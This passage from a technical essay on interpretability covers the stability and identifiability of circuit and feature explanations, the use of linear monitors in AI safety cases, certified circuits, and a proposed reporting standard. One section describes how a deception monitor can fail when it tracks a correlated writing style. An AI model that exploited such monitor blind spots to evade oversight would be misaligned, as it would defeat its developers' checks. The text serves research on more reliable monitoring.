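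Another experiment in the same study shows how a causal test can mislead. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced Qwen3-0.6B's preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the preference. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. In the loan example, deleting a supposed nationality subspace could change a head's attention even if the head made no distinction between nationalities. Swapping the activations' components in that subspace between applicants of different nationalities is a better test.

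Explanations also vary with the sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts for three standard tasks and searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. On average, two circuits shared 56 per cent of their combined connections, counting each distinct connection once. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at this level of overlap. With newly generated or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 80 per cent. Méloux and colleagues caution that some of this instability may be estimation error rather than non-identifiability.

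*Explanation Multiplicity* measured how such differences affect a statement that a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. It applied 15,840 combinations of analysis settings to GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. Each setting came from a published implementation. About half of the combinations produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

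| Analyses compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with statements that name only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The analyses most often attributed the behaviour to early layers (41 per cent), followed by late layers (28 per cent). These conclusions described circuits that were not interchangeable. When the circuits ran by themselves, the prompts that one got right were almost unrelated to those that another got right.

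The discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size at up to 200 connections, which shows that they contain some information. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits gave the more consistent statements. We can learn little about the model from this reversal, because large random circuits touch nearly every component, so the program almost always turns them into the same statement.

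The 73.2 per cent figure gives every combination of settings equal weight, whereas auditors would probably favour some, and more than half of the circuits came from one of the four evaluation metrics. It therefore isn't the probability that two real auditors would disagree. The study also covers only one small model and one task. But most pairs of statements differed even with the metric fixed, so agreeing on the metric alone would not be enough.

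All of these experiments tested circuits or groups of neurons, not directions from ΔC or Ω, so their rates don't apply to cross-covariance features. The SAE seed studies are closer because they compare individual directions, but they varied only the random seed. The constructed examples in earlier sections show that the choice of coordinates and the order of projections can change a statement based on ΔC, but they don't show how often this happens in trained models.

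A comparable test for ΔC would take fairly little compute. An analyst could combine three sets of mismatched keys, two coordinate systems, three rules for choosing the rank and two ways of projecting onto the subspace. The resulting 36 analyses of one head could all use the same recorded activations if the prompts include all three sets of keys. The analyst would then count how many analyses support the same statement.

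### When prediction or a subspace is enough

Despite these results, a safety case may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. This argument is strong when the explanation is used for monitoring. A linear monitor gives a key k the score wᵀVᵀk, where V is a basis of the recovered subspace and w is a list of weights. If another analyst reports the rotated basis VR, the weights Rᵀw give the same score, because the rotation cancels as it does in a swap.

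The rotation ambiguity therefore doesn't affect the monitor. It also doesn't matter whether the head uses the subspace, as long as the subspace predicts the behaviour of interest. According to Bu, monitors should have high recall under OpenAI's guidelines, meaning they should catch most cases of known kinds of misbehaviour. A developer can measure recall on labelled examples without knowing which directions are the true features.

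A monitor may predict a behaviour by detecting a property that only accompanies it. If a "deception" monitor detects a formal writing style, its recall will fall when the model deceives someone informally. The developer has to measure recall on inputs where deception and formal style occur separately, and measure it again after further training. Controlling the model requires more evidence than monitoring it, because a swap can act through directions that are normally dormant.

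A claim about a subspace may also be enough for some safeguards. If the developer removes the nationality subspace from a head's keys, the choice of basis for that subspace doesn't affect the result. The removal also deletes any other feature that overlaps with the subspace, so it is most practical when the subspace is small. It is therefore useful to know that nationality lies within 5 of a head's 128 dimensions, but not to know only that it lies within 100.

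Neither argument shows that a head does not use nationality. A monitor can work well on one representation of nationality while the head uses another. After one subspace is removed, the head may still use a representation of nationality outside it.

### Certified stability

Another reply is that researchers can guarantee stability instead of just measuring it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does this by running a circuit-discovery method on many random subsets of the data. For images, each run deletes each example with probability 0.6. A component is certified as part of the circuit if more than 95 per cent of runs include it, and as outside the circuit if more than 95 per cent exclude it. Otherwise, its status is undecided.

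The guarantee holds because changing examples in the data set makes no difference to a run that deletes all of them. If r examples are changed, a run deletes them all with probability 0.6^r, so the share of runs that include a component can change by at most 1 − 0.6^r. For one changed example this limit is 0.4, so a component that more than 95 per cent of runs included will still appear in a majority of them (more than 55 per cent). For two changed examples the limit is 0.64, and a majority is no longer guaranteed. Guaranteeing a majority against 59 changes, with the same 95 per cent threshold, requires deleting about 99 per cent of the examples in each run.

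Leaving out the uncertain components also improved the circuits. On the ImageNet photo dataset, the best certified circuits kept 34 per cent of the components and were 95 per cent accurate, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70 per cent and were 83 per cent accurate. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary ones with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections.

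The guarantee covers changes to the data while the discovery method stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, using the same sample of prompts reduced the disagreement between statements only from 73.2 to 73.1 per cent, so certification would probably have left most of that disagreement in place. Certification also can't correct a method that makes the same mistake on every sample, as PLS often does when samples are small. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of a model's behaviour.

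In the loan example, "certified out" would mean that the method still excludes a component when the data change slightly, not that the component has no effect. To apply the idea to ΔC, a researcher would need to turn its continuous output into yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the rank is at least two. The guarantee would then cover those decisions but not the exact directions.

### A reporting standard for interacting features

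The errors described earlier have different causes, so no single check can detect them all. A developer who cites interacting features in a safety case should report at least the following.

| Report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every singular value, with an estimate of the sampling error | Small gaps make individual directions unreliable even when their subspace is stable |
| The angles between subspaces from at least 100 resamples of whole prompts, and the recovery rate for artificial interactions | Resampling measures stability, and artificial interactions show whether the stable answer is correct |
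| The result in balanced coordinates, and in at least one other equivalent set | Equivalent weights can change the rank, the directions and the effect of a swap |
| The result with a different set of mismatched keys | The original contrast may have isolated a related feature |
| The effects of swapping the subspace, the rest of the vector and the whole vector, compared with subspaces from shuffled labels | A swap can have an effect that the network doesn't normally produce, and random directions are easy to beat |
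| The part of the score that the named features don't explain, and the heads and kinds of input not tested | Other interactions may be in the remainder |

The stability required depends on the claim. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average overlap of at least 80 per cent across at least 100 resamples. For a direction, a developer can work out the practical effect of an error in the angle. For example, if the developer removes a feature using an estimated direction that is off by 7 degrees, 12 per cent of the feature's length remains.

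The developer should also say how many defensible analyses lead to the same statement. *Explanation Multiplicity* proposes listing the reasonable settings in advance, publishing the program that turns results into statements, and filing a statement only if a required share of the analyses produce it. Its three thresholds for that share range from 80 to 95 per cent. The loosest would require at least 29 of the 36 analyses of ΔC described above to agree. That would show that the statement doesn't depend much on the choice of settings, but all 36 analyses could still share a flaw, such as a contrast that never separates nationality from language.

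The unexplained part of the score matters most for claims that a head does not use a feature. If the named features account for 90 per cent of the difference in score between two tokens, they may be good evidence that the head uses those features. But if the total difference is 5 logits, the remaining 10 per cent is 0.5 logits, enough to change the ratio of attention between the tokens by 65 per cent. The developer in the loan example would have to show that nationality has no part in that remainder.
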